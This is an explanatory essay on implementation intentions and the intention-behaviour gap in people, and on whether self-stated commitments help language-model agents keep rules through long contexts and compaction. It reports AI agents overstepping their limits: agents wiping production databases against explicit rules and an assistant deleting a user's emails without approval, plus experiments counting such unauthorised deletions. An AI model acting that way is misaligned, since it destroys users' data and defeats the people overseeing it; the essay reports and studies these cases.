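# Implementation intentions, public commitment and self-consistency in people, and whether they carry over to AI agents

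## Intentions, commitments and language-model agents: the basic concepts

People often say in advance what they will do, whether by setting a goal, making a plan, giving a promise or answering a survey question about next week. For about fifty years, psychologists have measured how far such statements predict, and sometimes change, what people do next. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that their text turns into actions. Suppose a coding agent starts a long task by writing "I will not touch the production database", meaning the live database that a company's customers rely on. Does writing this make the agent less likely to touch the database hours later?

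AI agents sometimes destroy databases despite rules against it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, another agent erased the production database and backups of a small company, PocketOS, on April 24, 2026. Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that this agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The rules in both cases came from people, so we can't tell from these accidents whether the agents would have followed a rule more reliably if they had put it in their own words.

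There are two reasons to think it might. The first is an analogy with people, who carry out their intentions more often when they have made a specific plan and who, according to several theories of consistency, adjust later acts to fit earlier ones. The second, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that a language model produces each output from the text in its context, and a sentence about the production database is part of that text.

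### Goals, plans, promises and answers

*The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) defines a goal intention as a statement of what a person wants to achieve. An example is "I intend to leave the customers' data intact." An implementation intention, or if-then plan, ties a particular situation to a particular response: "If a command is about to write to the production server, then I will stop and ask." The situation is meant to trigger the response, so the plan only works if the person or agent notices the situation.

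"I will not touch the production database" names a behaviour but no situation, so it does not quite fit either of these. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, would call it a behavioural intention.

A promise has a second party. If the agent addresses the same words to its user, the user can rely on them, and can complain or withdraw trust when the agent breaks them. Whatever force the promise has beyond the bare intention has to come from that audience and that cost, or from a self that lasts long enough to mind having broken its word. (Commitment is the wider term, for any statement or act that binds its maker to later behaviour, in their own eyes or in other people's.)

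Answering a question about future behaviour requires the least of the speaker. If someone asks an agent "Will you need to change the production database?" and it answers "No", nobody has asked it to resolve or promise anything. In people, even answering such a question sometimes changes behaviour, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect.

### The gap between intention and behaviour

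Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between the intentions people reported and their later behaviour, as Sheeran and Webb recount. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with variation in intention, which here is 0.53², or about 28%. This is large by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

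Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, put the correlation lower, at 0.42 over 465 studies. It falls to 0.22 in the 239 studies that also took account of past behavior. For example, someone who already runs three times a week will say she intends to run, and will run, but the intention may have very little effect on whether she does.

To find out whether intentions affect behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and measure what they then do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. They report standardized effect sizes (d), which are the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The treatments raised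 intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

Even 0.36 probably overstates the effect of intentions on behaviour. Conner and Norman point to 15 further experiments in the same review where the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Treatments can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can act. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.36 leaves 0.16 for the intention itself, though this is crude, since the two sets of experiments tested different treatments on different people. Conner and Norman also cite two later reviews, which don't settle the matter. In a review of 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In a review of 25 experiments on activity and healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Intentions do seem to have some causal effect,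 but the estimated size depends a good deal on which studies are pooled.

Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". They estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Some people forget. In one experiment Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did so when their attention was divided. Others miss the chance to act, have second thoughts or give in to a temptation.

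The best sign that a person will act on an intention is its stability over time. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with unstable ones.

### Reading an effect size

The usual rule of thumb calls a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Percentages are easier to judge. When the behaviour is a yes-or-no matter, a standard formula turns d into an odds ratio:

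ln(odds ratio) = d × π/√3

The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. The formula is based on a model in which each person has some hidden readiness to act, and acts when it passes a threshold. If readiness follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails), its standard deviation is π/√3, about 1.81, on the log-odds scale.

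Sheeran and Webb report an average effect of d = 0.65 for if-then plans. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.81 gives 1.18, and e raised to 1.18 gives an odds ratio of about 3.25. If half the comparison group acts, its odds of acting are 1, so the planners' odds are 3.25 and about 76% of them act (3.25/4.25). The table repeats this calculation for smaller effects and other starting points.

| d | from 10% | from 50% | from 90% |
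|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13% | 57% | 92% |
| 0.27 | 15% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.36 | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 27% | 76% | 97% |

The formula can also convert percentages into d. Sheeran and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92% of women who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening appointment went on to attend, against 69% of women who made no such plan. That is a d of about 0.9, well above the average for if-then plans, so this best-known example shouldn't be taken as typical of the literature.

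Reviewers calculate their averages by meta-analysis. They convert the result of every study they can find to a common scale and take a weighted mean, with larger studies counting for more. They cannot find every study, because journals and authors have long preferred positive results. This publication bias can badly distort the average when studies are small. Suppose the true effect is 0.15 and many teams test it with 30 people in each group. At that size, a result reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only if the observed d is above roughly 0.52. If only the significant results are published, every published study will overstate the true effect more than threefold, and averaging them won't remove the error.

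Webb and Sheeran's review was similarly selective, since it included only experiments that significantly raised intentions. The 0.66 effect on intentions is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the gap between intention and behaviour may look a little wider than it is.

When small studies report bigger effects than large ones, missing null results are a likely reason. Many statistical methods for correcting publication bias use this pattern to estimate what the average effect would have been without the bias. But they have to assume something about which studies are missing, and different methods can give quite different answers for the same literature. A registered replication doesn't need such assumptions. Researchers publicly fix the method and analysis before repeating an experiment, often with a journal's agreement to publish whatever they find. One large registered replication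 can deserve more trust than an uncorrected average of many small studies.

### What a language-model agent carries forward

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training sets and which ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a model to take actions. A program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies to the user, which ends one turn. The program then adds the user's next message to the end of everything so far.

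The model keeps no internal record of having written "I will not touch the production database". Codex resends the history with every request, including the agent's own earlier words, and the model works from that text, which is its context. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The agent's own words have the assistant role, so its sentence about the database has less formal weight than the same rule from a user.

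That leaves three ways for the sentence to affect a later action: it is still in the context, the agent retrieves it from external memory such as a file of notes, or later training has built it into the weights. Such training doesn't ordinarily happen in the middle of a task. This list sets aside anything the sentence has already led the agent to do, such as giving up its own write access.

The context is also finite. When a conversation approaches the limit, most agent programs compact it, usually by having a model write a summary and continuing from that alone. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the assistant "lost my original instruction", as Willison (2026) quotes her, and began deleting. According to the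 blog VelvetShark, she had given the instruction only in chat. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule about getting approval first in MEMORY.md, a file it can reread.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this incident into an experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost it (about 37%). When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, violations fell from 30 to 13 but did not stop.

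Summaries also tend to lose rules like "don't touch the database". Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to leave alone. Their explanation is that the agent can reread the work itself in files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Models differed widely. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The request for a summary had explicitly asked for constraints.

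This suggests one modest way an agent's own statement could help. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes restate a user's constraint while they work. This puts another copy of it later in the history, and most of the summarizing models they tested kept late copies better than early ones.

Text that stays in the context can also lose influence over what a model does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read and acknowledge a list of formatting rules early in a debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma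 4 31B's compliance barely declined. These were formatting rules, so the results may not apply to higher-stakes instructions, such as those protecting a production database. Acknowledging the rules didn't prevent Mistral's decline, though it may have helped somewhat, since Gamage had no comparison group that skipped the acknowledgement.

Almost all of this concerns rules that users wrote. An informative comparison for the coding agent would put the same sentence at the same place in the context, once as the agent's own words and once as somebody else's. If the agent avoids the database equally often in both cases, and more often than with no sentence at all, that is a content effect, meaning that the text changed its behaviour regardless of who wrote it. Any further difference that appears only when the words are the agent's own, or when the context presents them as its own, is an authorship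 effect. Human theories of consistency predict an authorship effect because they are about people living up to what they themselves have said.

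## If-then plans in people: how they work and how well

An if-then plan is supposed to help people act on their goals without relying on a wish to live up to their own words. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the idea in 1993, argued that a plan changes what people notice and how they start to act, so that when the moment comes they don't have to recall the goal or decide again. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as handing control of the action to a chosen situation. Someone who plans "If I have made my first cup of tea, then I will take my pill" decides once, in advance, and then only has to notice that she has made the tea.

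### From noticing the cue to starting the response

Gollwitzer's account starts with the "if" part of the plan. Choosing a situation in advance makes the idea of it more active in memory, or more "accessible" in psychologists' terms. The planner should then notice the situation sooner, even when she is busy with something else.

*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) cites several laboratory studies of this step. In one, by Anja Achtziger, Ute Bayer and Gollwitzer, participants heard different words in each ear and had to repeat the words from one ear aloud while ignoring the other. The experimenters then played words describing the planned situation into the ignored ear. These words disrupted people who had made an if-then plan much more than people who had only set themselves the goal, because the words caught the planners' attention,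 as the theory predicts.

The second step is the link between the "if" and the "then". Once the person notices the cue, the response is supposed to start quickly and with little deliberation, much as a habit would, but without the many repetitions a habit needs. Gollwitzer calls this "strategic automaticity", meaning that a person makes one deliberate decision and from then on the action starts more or less by itself.

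If the planned response needs little thought, people should still manage it when another task occupies their attention. Veronika Brandstätter, Angelika Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) tested this by giving students two tasks at once. The main task was to memorize material or to track a moving object on a screen, and it was easy for some students and hard for others. Meanwhile, the students had to press a button whenever a number appeared, but not when a letter did. Some also planned to press especially fast if the number was 3. The others only familiarized themselves with the 3, so that both groups would have that number in mind. The planners responded faster to the 3, even when the main task was hard. Chou points out in *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, that the planners' faster responses did not worsen their performance on the main task.

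Chou also describes 2009 experiments in which Bayer and colleagues flashed the cue too briefly for participants to see it consciously. People who had made a plan still prepared the planned response faster.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that both steps are real. But they measure fractions of a second, in tasks where people only press a button or say a word. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* points out that starting a task doesn't ensure finishing it. A cue can get a student to open her notes, for example, but she still has to study. How much a faster start helps therefore depends on whether the person had trouble starting.

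### What a plan can cost

The same two steps can also do harm, because a plan that draws attention to one cue may draw it away from others that would have served the goal just as well. Elizabeth Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen (2007) asked people to listen to a recorded story and respond to every five-letter word. Some made if-then plans for two particular words that came up often. They did better on those two words and worse on the other five-letter words, although all of them counted equally. *Goal Implementation: The Benefits and Costs of If-Then Planning*, a later chapter by Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, discusses such losses alongside the gains.

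A quick, automatic response is also a liability when the situation has changed. *More than planned* (Bieleke, 2018) reports three experiments on situations that people had not planned for. Participants made a plan for one kind of object, then sorted objects into categories. The other objects varied in whether they resembled the planned one and whether they called for the same response. In two experiments, objects that were similar enough to the planned one also triggered the planned response. This helped when that response was right and hurt speed or accuracy when it was wrong. In one experiment, planners also did worse when an object looked quite different from the planned one but needed the same response.

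Both problems could also occur outside the laboratory. The woman who takes her pill with her first cup of tea may forget it on a morning when she has coffee at the station. If her doctor changes the dose, she may swallow the old one before she remembers the change.

According to Silicon Canals, which summarizes a 2025 review by Sheeran and Gollwitzer, plans *not* to do something, such as "If I see biscuits, then I will not eat them", can make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Naming a replacement ("then I will eat an apple") may be safer. The coding agent's "I will not touch the production database" is also a negative plan. But a negative plan helped some children in an experiment that Breitwieser and Reinelt describe. The children planned "If I hear a tone, I will not press any key!" Those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) got better at holding back, while the others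 showed no benefit.

### Pills, vaccines, votes and gym visits

The practical evidence is older than the theory. Rogers (2017) describes an early experiment at Yale University in which researchers encouraged seniors to get a tetanus shot. Of the students who also looked through their weekly schedules for a suitable time and planned a route to the health centre, 28% got the shot, compared with about 3% of those who received only the encouragement. A trial of that size would not be convincing by itself today, but the difference was large enough to start people thinking about planning separately from persuasion.

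Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) first asked students about projects they hoped to finish over a winter break. Chou reports that students completed 62% of their difficult projects when they had planned when and where to act, and 22% when they hadn't. For easy projects, planning made little difference (84% against 78%). But the students had decided for themselves whether to plan, so the planners may have cared more about their projects. In a second study, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter assigned every student a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve, due within two days of the holiday. They asked a randomly chosen half to plan when and where to write it, and these students were more than twice as likely as the others to write it on time.

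One of the most impressive results for if-then plans on a behaviour that matters comes from a trial of epilepsy medication. Patients who miss doses run a higher risk of dangerous seizures, and many miss them because they forget. *Enhancing antiepileptic drug adherence* (2009) randomized 81 patients, and 69 completed a month of monitoring. One group, the planners, filled in a short questionnaire that linked taking their tablets to a time, a place and another activity. Electronic caps recorded every opening of the pill bottles. Planners took 78.8% of their doses on schedule, compared with 55.3% in the comparison group. They took the correct dose on 88.7% of days, compared with 65.3%. They took 93.4% of all doses, on schedule or not, compared with 79.1%, so they missed about two-thirds fewer.

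The trial's strengths are that the caps don't depend on patients' memory or honesty, though a patient can open a bottle without swallowing a pill, and that "on schedule" had a fixed meaning. O'Carroll, Dennis and colleagues (2010), in *Improving adherence to medication in stroke survivors (IAMSS)*, define it as within three hours of the set time. They also note that patients with the greatest cognitive impairment benefited most. This fits the theory well, because a plan is supposed to reduce the need for prospective memory, the ability to remember an intended action at the right moment.

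The epilepsy trial was small and short. Plumpton, Brown and Reuber (2015), in *Economic evaluation of a behavior-modifying intervention to enhance antiepileptic drug adherence*, estimated a 94% chance that the questionnaire is cost-effective at the threshold they used for Britain's National Health Service. But they said that a substantive trial was still needed to establish how well it works. O'Carroll's group ran the closest thing to a second test, trying planning with stroke survivors over three months. Patients in the planning group took 97% of doses on schedule, against 87% in the comparison group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Researchers had also discussed these patients' worries about their medicines with them, so the full ten-point difference can't be credited to the plans.

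Larger field trials usually replace the individual session with a cheap prompt. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial at a large firm that offered its employees free flu shots at work. Everyone received a mailing with the times and places of the clinics. Of those who got nothing more, 33.1% had the shot. A prompt to write down the date they planned to go raised this by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. A prompt to write down both a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points, which was statistically significant. The trial doesn't show that the more specific plan worked better, because the three groups had only about 3,300 employees in total and the 2.7-point gap between the two prompts could easily have been chance.

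David Nickerson and Todd Rogers (2010) tested voting plans on a much larger scale, with 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked people whether they intended to vote, then when they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people assigned to no call, according to The Behavioral Scientist.

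That difference of 0.9 points understates what a call did for those who took it, because most people never picked up. If the calls had no effect on people the callers didn't reach, the effect on those they did reach is the overall difference divided by the share reached:

effect among those reached = 0.9 points ÷ share reached

Nickerson and Rogers estimated this effect at 4.1 points, so the callers must have reached about 22% of the people on their list. The effect was 9.1 points in households with a single eligible voter and not significant in households with more than one. Perhaps people who live with other voters already have a plan or get reminded, but subgroup results like this one often fail to replicate. The comparison with no call also doesn't show how much of the 4.1 points came from the plan and how much from a reminder of the election.

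Getting a flu shot and voting in a primary are one-time actions, but exercise, like taking tablets, has to be repeated. In the best-known trial of planning for exercise, Carrera and colleagues (2018, *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*) randomized 877 people at a private gym. One group chose the days and times they intended to come over the next two weeks. The other group recorded the days they had exercised over the previous two weeks. Planning did not increase attendance. The estimate was close to zero and fairly precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Participants took the planning seriously, and most of them believed that it helps.

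A defender of the theory could reply that "Thursday at 6 pm" isn't a proper if-then plan. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) makes this argument about planning studies in general, on the grounds that people often don't notice a clock time at the right moment and that "going for a run" requires preparations they can also forget. This is a fair reason to discount the gym trial, but it applies equally to the flu-shot trial, whose successful prompt also asked only for a date and a time.

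A better explanation may be the obstacle people faced. Patients who forget their tablets want to take them, the action takes a few seconds, and the cue occurs every day. Gym members who miss a session mostly remember that they meant to go, but they are tired or working late, and a plan to go on Thursday at 6 pm does little to help with either.

### How the average has fallen

The trials above were chosen because they are well known, so an average over all of the research should be a better guide. That average has fallen by about half. Sheeran's analysis of the first 15 studies, cited by Sheeran and colleagues, put it at d = 0.70. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran reported 0.65 over 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, and this became the standard figure. In 2024 the two of them and Olivia Listrom published an analysis of 642 tests, whose overall average was 0.36 (95%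 confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40), according to The Behavioral Scientist.

The overall figure combines different kinds of outcome. Some of the 642 tests measured thoughts or feelings, such as how quickly people recognized a word or how well they controlled their disgust. The averages for the different types ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Behaviour had the lowest average, 0.27, and Chou counts 301 tests behind it. This is the relevant average for judging whether planning makes people do what they intended, and it is less than half the figure that made the technique famous.

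| Analysis | Tests | Average effect | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran, 2002 | 15 | 0.70 | – |
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006 | 94 | 0.65 | – |
| Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024 | 642 | 0.36 | 0.35 or 0.15 |
| The same, behaviour only | 301 | 0.27 | – |
| Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026 (children) | 52 | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.39 |

The average effect may have fallen because the early studies were small. The 94 tests in the 2006 meta-analysis had a little over 8,000 participants in total, or about 45 per group if every test had two groups. With groups of that size, only an observed d above roughly 0.42 is statistically significant, so publication bias could have inflated the average a good deal. Gollwitzer and Sheeran checked for this by comparing published with unpublished studies, and found nearly the same average in both (0.65 and 0.67). But reviewers find unpublished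 studies mostly by asking colleagues, and the ones they hear about may not resemble the ones they don't.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Melum and Martiny-Huenger describe three successive meta-analyses of plans for healthy eating, which put the effect at 0.51, then 0.33, then 0.26. The first included a warning that some of its comparison groups were of poor quality. If one group makes a plan and the other does nothing, the measured effect of the plan includes any effect of the extra attention.

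Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own, stricter analysis included only plans that tied a perceivable cue to a specific action, and only comparison groups that had received the same encouragement to eat better. Over 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, planners ate 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than the comparison groups. At 80 grams a portion, that is about 23 grams a day, or one extra apple or carrot every three or four days. Participants reported their own intake, and those who had just planned to eat more fruit may have been more likely to remember eating it, so the true effect could be smaller.

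### How much to correct for missing studies

Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found strong evidence of publication bias among their 642 tests. One correction for it left the average effect almost unchanged at d = 0.35, while another cut it to 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22. Breitwieser and Reinelt report the same fall from 0.36 to 0.15. The dispute is over which correction to believe, and the choice makes a practical difference. If half of the people in a comparison group would act anyway, a d of 0.35 means about 65% of planners act, and a d of 0.15 means 57%.

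The milder correction, called trim-and-fill, starts from a plot of each study's effect against its precision. The plot is symmetrical if the small studies are scattered evenly around the average. If small studies with weak results seem to be missing, the method adds mirror images of the strong ones and recalculates the average. It works poorly when journals select for statistical significance rather than turning down the lowest results, because the gaps in the plot are then not the ones the method is designed to fill.

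The harsher correction is robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines many models rather than relying on one account of how studies go missing. The models differ in whether if-then plans have an effect and in whether the published results are biased. In some of the models with bias, journals publish significant results more readily, and in others, reported effects grow as studies get less precise. The better a model predicted the data, the more it counts towards the final estimate.

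The models in which effects grow with imprecision do much of the shrinking in a case like this one, and they are simple enough to write down. One common version fits a line through all of the studies:

reported effect = a + b × SE²

SE is a study's standard error, which gets smaller as the sample gets larger. The term b × SE² represents the exaggeration in small studies. If a study had no sampling error, SE would be 0 and the expected effect would be a, so a is the corrected estimate.

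The formula attributes every difference in effect between small and large studies to bias, so the correction may remove a true effect along with the false ones. Planning may really work better in a small laboratory study, where an experimenter sits with each participant, has them rehearse the plan and measures the result within the hour, than in a large field trial, where an organization posts a prompt to thousands of people, many of whom never read it.

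Breitwieser and Reinelt's analysis of children shows most clearly how much this matters, because they registered their methods in advance and tried several corrections on the same studies. They collected 52 effects from 42 studies with 12,957 children and found an average of 0.31 (measured in g, a version of d adjusted for small samples). The line-fitting method lowered this to 0.15. A selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to appear in the literature than non-significant ones, raised it to 0.38, and three related methods gave between 0.35 and 0.39.

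The selection model adjusted the estimate upward because 36 of the 52 effects were not statistically significant, and the model showed no sign that such results were less likely to enter the literature. This supports the objection. Seven of the effects came from German student theses, which did not need a journal's acceptance.

Other results suggest a smaller effect. When Breitwieser and Reinelt also dropped the outliers, effects that lay well outside the range of the rest, the average fell to 0.18 without any model of bias, and nearly all of the disagreement between the studies disappeared. One of the dropped effects was 2.85, more than nine times the original average, which is hard to believe for a one-sentence plan. The methods that gave high figures also have known problems with data like these. Two of the four become unreliable when studies disagree as much as these did.

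Breitwieser and Reinelt also found no significant difference between laboratory and field studies, or between outcomes measured early and late. The objection holds only if at least one of those differences exists. They had so few studies that they could have missed one, but they did find larger effects, around 0.5, after excluding the studies with the highest risk of bias. They take this to mean that the better studies found larger effects, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that the effect is mostly an artefact.

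The large field trials provide a check that doesn't depend on a statistical correction. Under the odds-ratio formula, the 4.2-point rise in flu shots is a d of about 0.10, and the 4.1-point rise among voters who took the call is about 0.09. The gym trial's effect was near zero, so all three are below 0.15 and well below 0.35. These trials tested simple prompts rather than carefully rehearsed plans, so they don't show how well a good plan can work at its best. But they are representative of what planning does when an organization rolls it out to thousands of people, and for estimating that effect, the harsher correction looks closer to the truth.

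The corrected figure for behaviour alone could be lower still, since the 0.15 covers all types of outcome and the uncorrected figure for behaviour was 0.27. Cutting 0.27 in the same proportion would give about 0.11. This is only a guess, because the bias may differ between outcomes, but correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate in the latest of the three healthy-eating analyses from 0.26 to 0.12.

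The true effect is very unlikely to be zero, however. Even the Bayesian interval excludes zero, and Chou notes that this analysis still found extreme evidence that plans have an effect. A benefit of 0.1 to 0.2 is also worth having when a plan takes only one sentence. But 0.65 is no longer a credible forecast of how much planning will change people's behaviour.

### Which plans help, and whom

If the objection about small studies is partly right, the conditions under which plans work matter more than the average effect. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found larger effects for plans in an if-then format (0.43) than for plans in the form of schedules (0.29). The effect was also larger for plans that people had rehearsed at least once (0.45) than for plans they had not rehearsed (0.33).

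Both comparisons favour the theory, which predicts that the if-then format and rehearsal each strengthen the link between cue and response. But the comparisons are between different studies, which also differ in other ways. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that a study counted as "if-then" only if Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer could recover the plans' wording. This is easy when the experimenter gives everyone the same sentence, as in most laboratory work, and usually impossible when hundreds of people write their own. Some of the if-then format's apparent advantage may therefore come from the laboratory setting. None of these moderator figures has been corrected for publication bias.

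Motivation has better support, because researchers have tested it within single experiments. In the first of two studies, Sheeran and colleagues measured how strongly participants held a goal and had some of them make a plan for it. The plan helped only those with strong goal intentions. In the second study, they activated a goal without participants being aware of it, and plans affected performance only when that goal was relevant to the task. So the cue triggers the planned response only while the person has the goal, unlike a reflex such as a knee jerk.

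Exercise studies show the same pattern. Silicon Canals reports a meta-analysis in which planning had around zero effect on people with little intention to exercise and a small-to-medium effect on people who strongly intended to. This also helps explain the unusually large effect in the cervical screening study. The Behavioral Scientist notes that both groups in that study were already highly motivated, and that only half of the women who received a questionnaire returned it. Plans may be most useful to people like these, who want to act but haven't yet done so.

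Who writes the plan seems to matter much less. Chou cites a 2009 trial by Christopher Armitage in which people cut down on alcohol about equally whether they wrote their own if-then plans or received them ready-made. Among children, plans from the experimenter tended to do better than plans the children devised, though the difference was not significant. In two studies that rated the children's own plans, only the good ones helped.

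An if-then plan can do little good even if the person carries it out perfectly. Breitwieser and Reinelt imagine a child who wants to eat more fruit and plans to have an apple whenever her favourite television show is on. If the show airs once a week, she will eat only one more apple a week. For a plan to help, the cue has to come up often enough and the response has to make a real difference to the goal.

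The theory also implies that people who find it hard to control their own behaviour should gain the most, because a plan helps them do what others manage without one. The results for epilepsy patients with cognitive impairment and for children fit this. Effects were larger in younger samples, and averaged 0.55 among children who had ADHD or were likely to have it. But all of the ADHD studies date from 2004 to 2011, when reported effects were generally larger. It will be hard to tell how much of the 0.55 is due to the children and how much to the period until someone repeats the studies with larger samples.

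## Acting on a delayed intention in language-model agents

An if-then plan helps only if something detects the cue. A person who plans to take a pill with her first cup of tea is awake and in the kitchen when the cue occurs. A language model runs only when a program sends it text, so an agent that writes "if the tests fail tonight, then I will undo the release" may not be running when the tests fail.

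Noticing the cue and acting on it depends on prospective memory, which psychologists distinguish from retrospective memory, the ability to recall something when asked. They also distinguish intentions tied to an event ("when the parcel comes") from those tied to a time ("at nine o'clock"). *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on an account by Matthias Kliegel and colleagues (2002), who divided the process into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. The 2026 paper also cites research finding that people sometimes repeat an intended action they have already carried out.

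The stages differ slightly for an agent. First, the context or a file has to hold the intention. The cue then has to reach the model as text, and the model has to connect it with the intention. Finally, the agent has to act, or hold back if the intention no longer applies. The intention can be lost when a program compacts a long conversation, but agents often fail to act even on intentions still in their context.

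### Instructions that stay in view

Each prompt in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) contained a writing task with a formatting instruction, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added other work to the prompt: trivia, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic or a news article to summarize. The instruction stayed in the context throughout, so storage could not fail. A program checked whether the model's response obeyed the instruction.

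Without added tasks, the three models followed between 86% and 89% of the instructions. Mittal reports a drop of 2 to 21% with added tasks, although the detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. The average drop was 6.0 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.9 for o4-mini and 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and each model did worst with five arithmetic problems.

Compliance fell most for actions due at the end of the response. Adding one arithmetic problem cut compliance with instructions to end on an exact phrase by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Each figure is based on only six instructions, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every word, whereas a closing phrase is due once, after hundreds of words about something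 else.

Gamage found the reverse over a long conversation, where Mistral Large 3 increasingly broke a ban on bullet points but always included a required incident number. The results may differ because Gamage's model wrote many replies, and each reply with the incident number was an example for the next, as an early slip into bullet points would have been. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that prohibitions like "don't touch the database" are generally safer than delayed actions.

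Mittal also tried a version of the prompt with a reminder, and compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added work. However, this version changed several things at once. It put the instruction first, under a capitalized heading, and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow it. It also dropped the original essay-writing task.

In a separate test with up to five instructions at a time, Mittal compared results with and without the closing sentence, changing nothing else. The sentence raised compliance by an average of 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, though in one condition compliance was 20 points lower with it. With only ten prompts per condition, the extreme results mean little. But the small averages suggest that much of the recovery in the main experiment came from the other changes.

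Having to follow a formatting instruction also made o4-mini less accurate at arithmetic. It solved 93% of single problems without the instruction and 86% with it. (Mittal highlights a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem with a chain of three.) Research that Mittal cites found that people also do worse on their main task when they have to keep an intention in mind. If-then plans seem to prevent this in people, but Mittal's experiments don't show whether they would do the same for a model.

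### Recognizing that the moment has come

Noticing that a user is about to make a mistake is harder for a model than noticing that a response is ending. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder skill in *TriggerBench*, with 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later writes "I've arrived." The assistant should then bring up the cello without being asked.

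Each scenario has a clean version and one where the user adds an unrelated request to the final message. Many also have a version where the problem has already gone away, for instance because the user has restored a security setting, and the right response is to say nothing about it. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the replies.

| Model | Cue alone | Cue plus another request | Should stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
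| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

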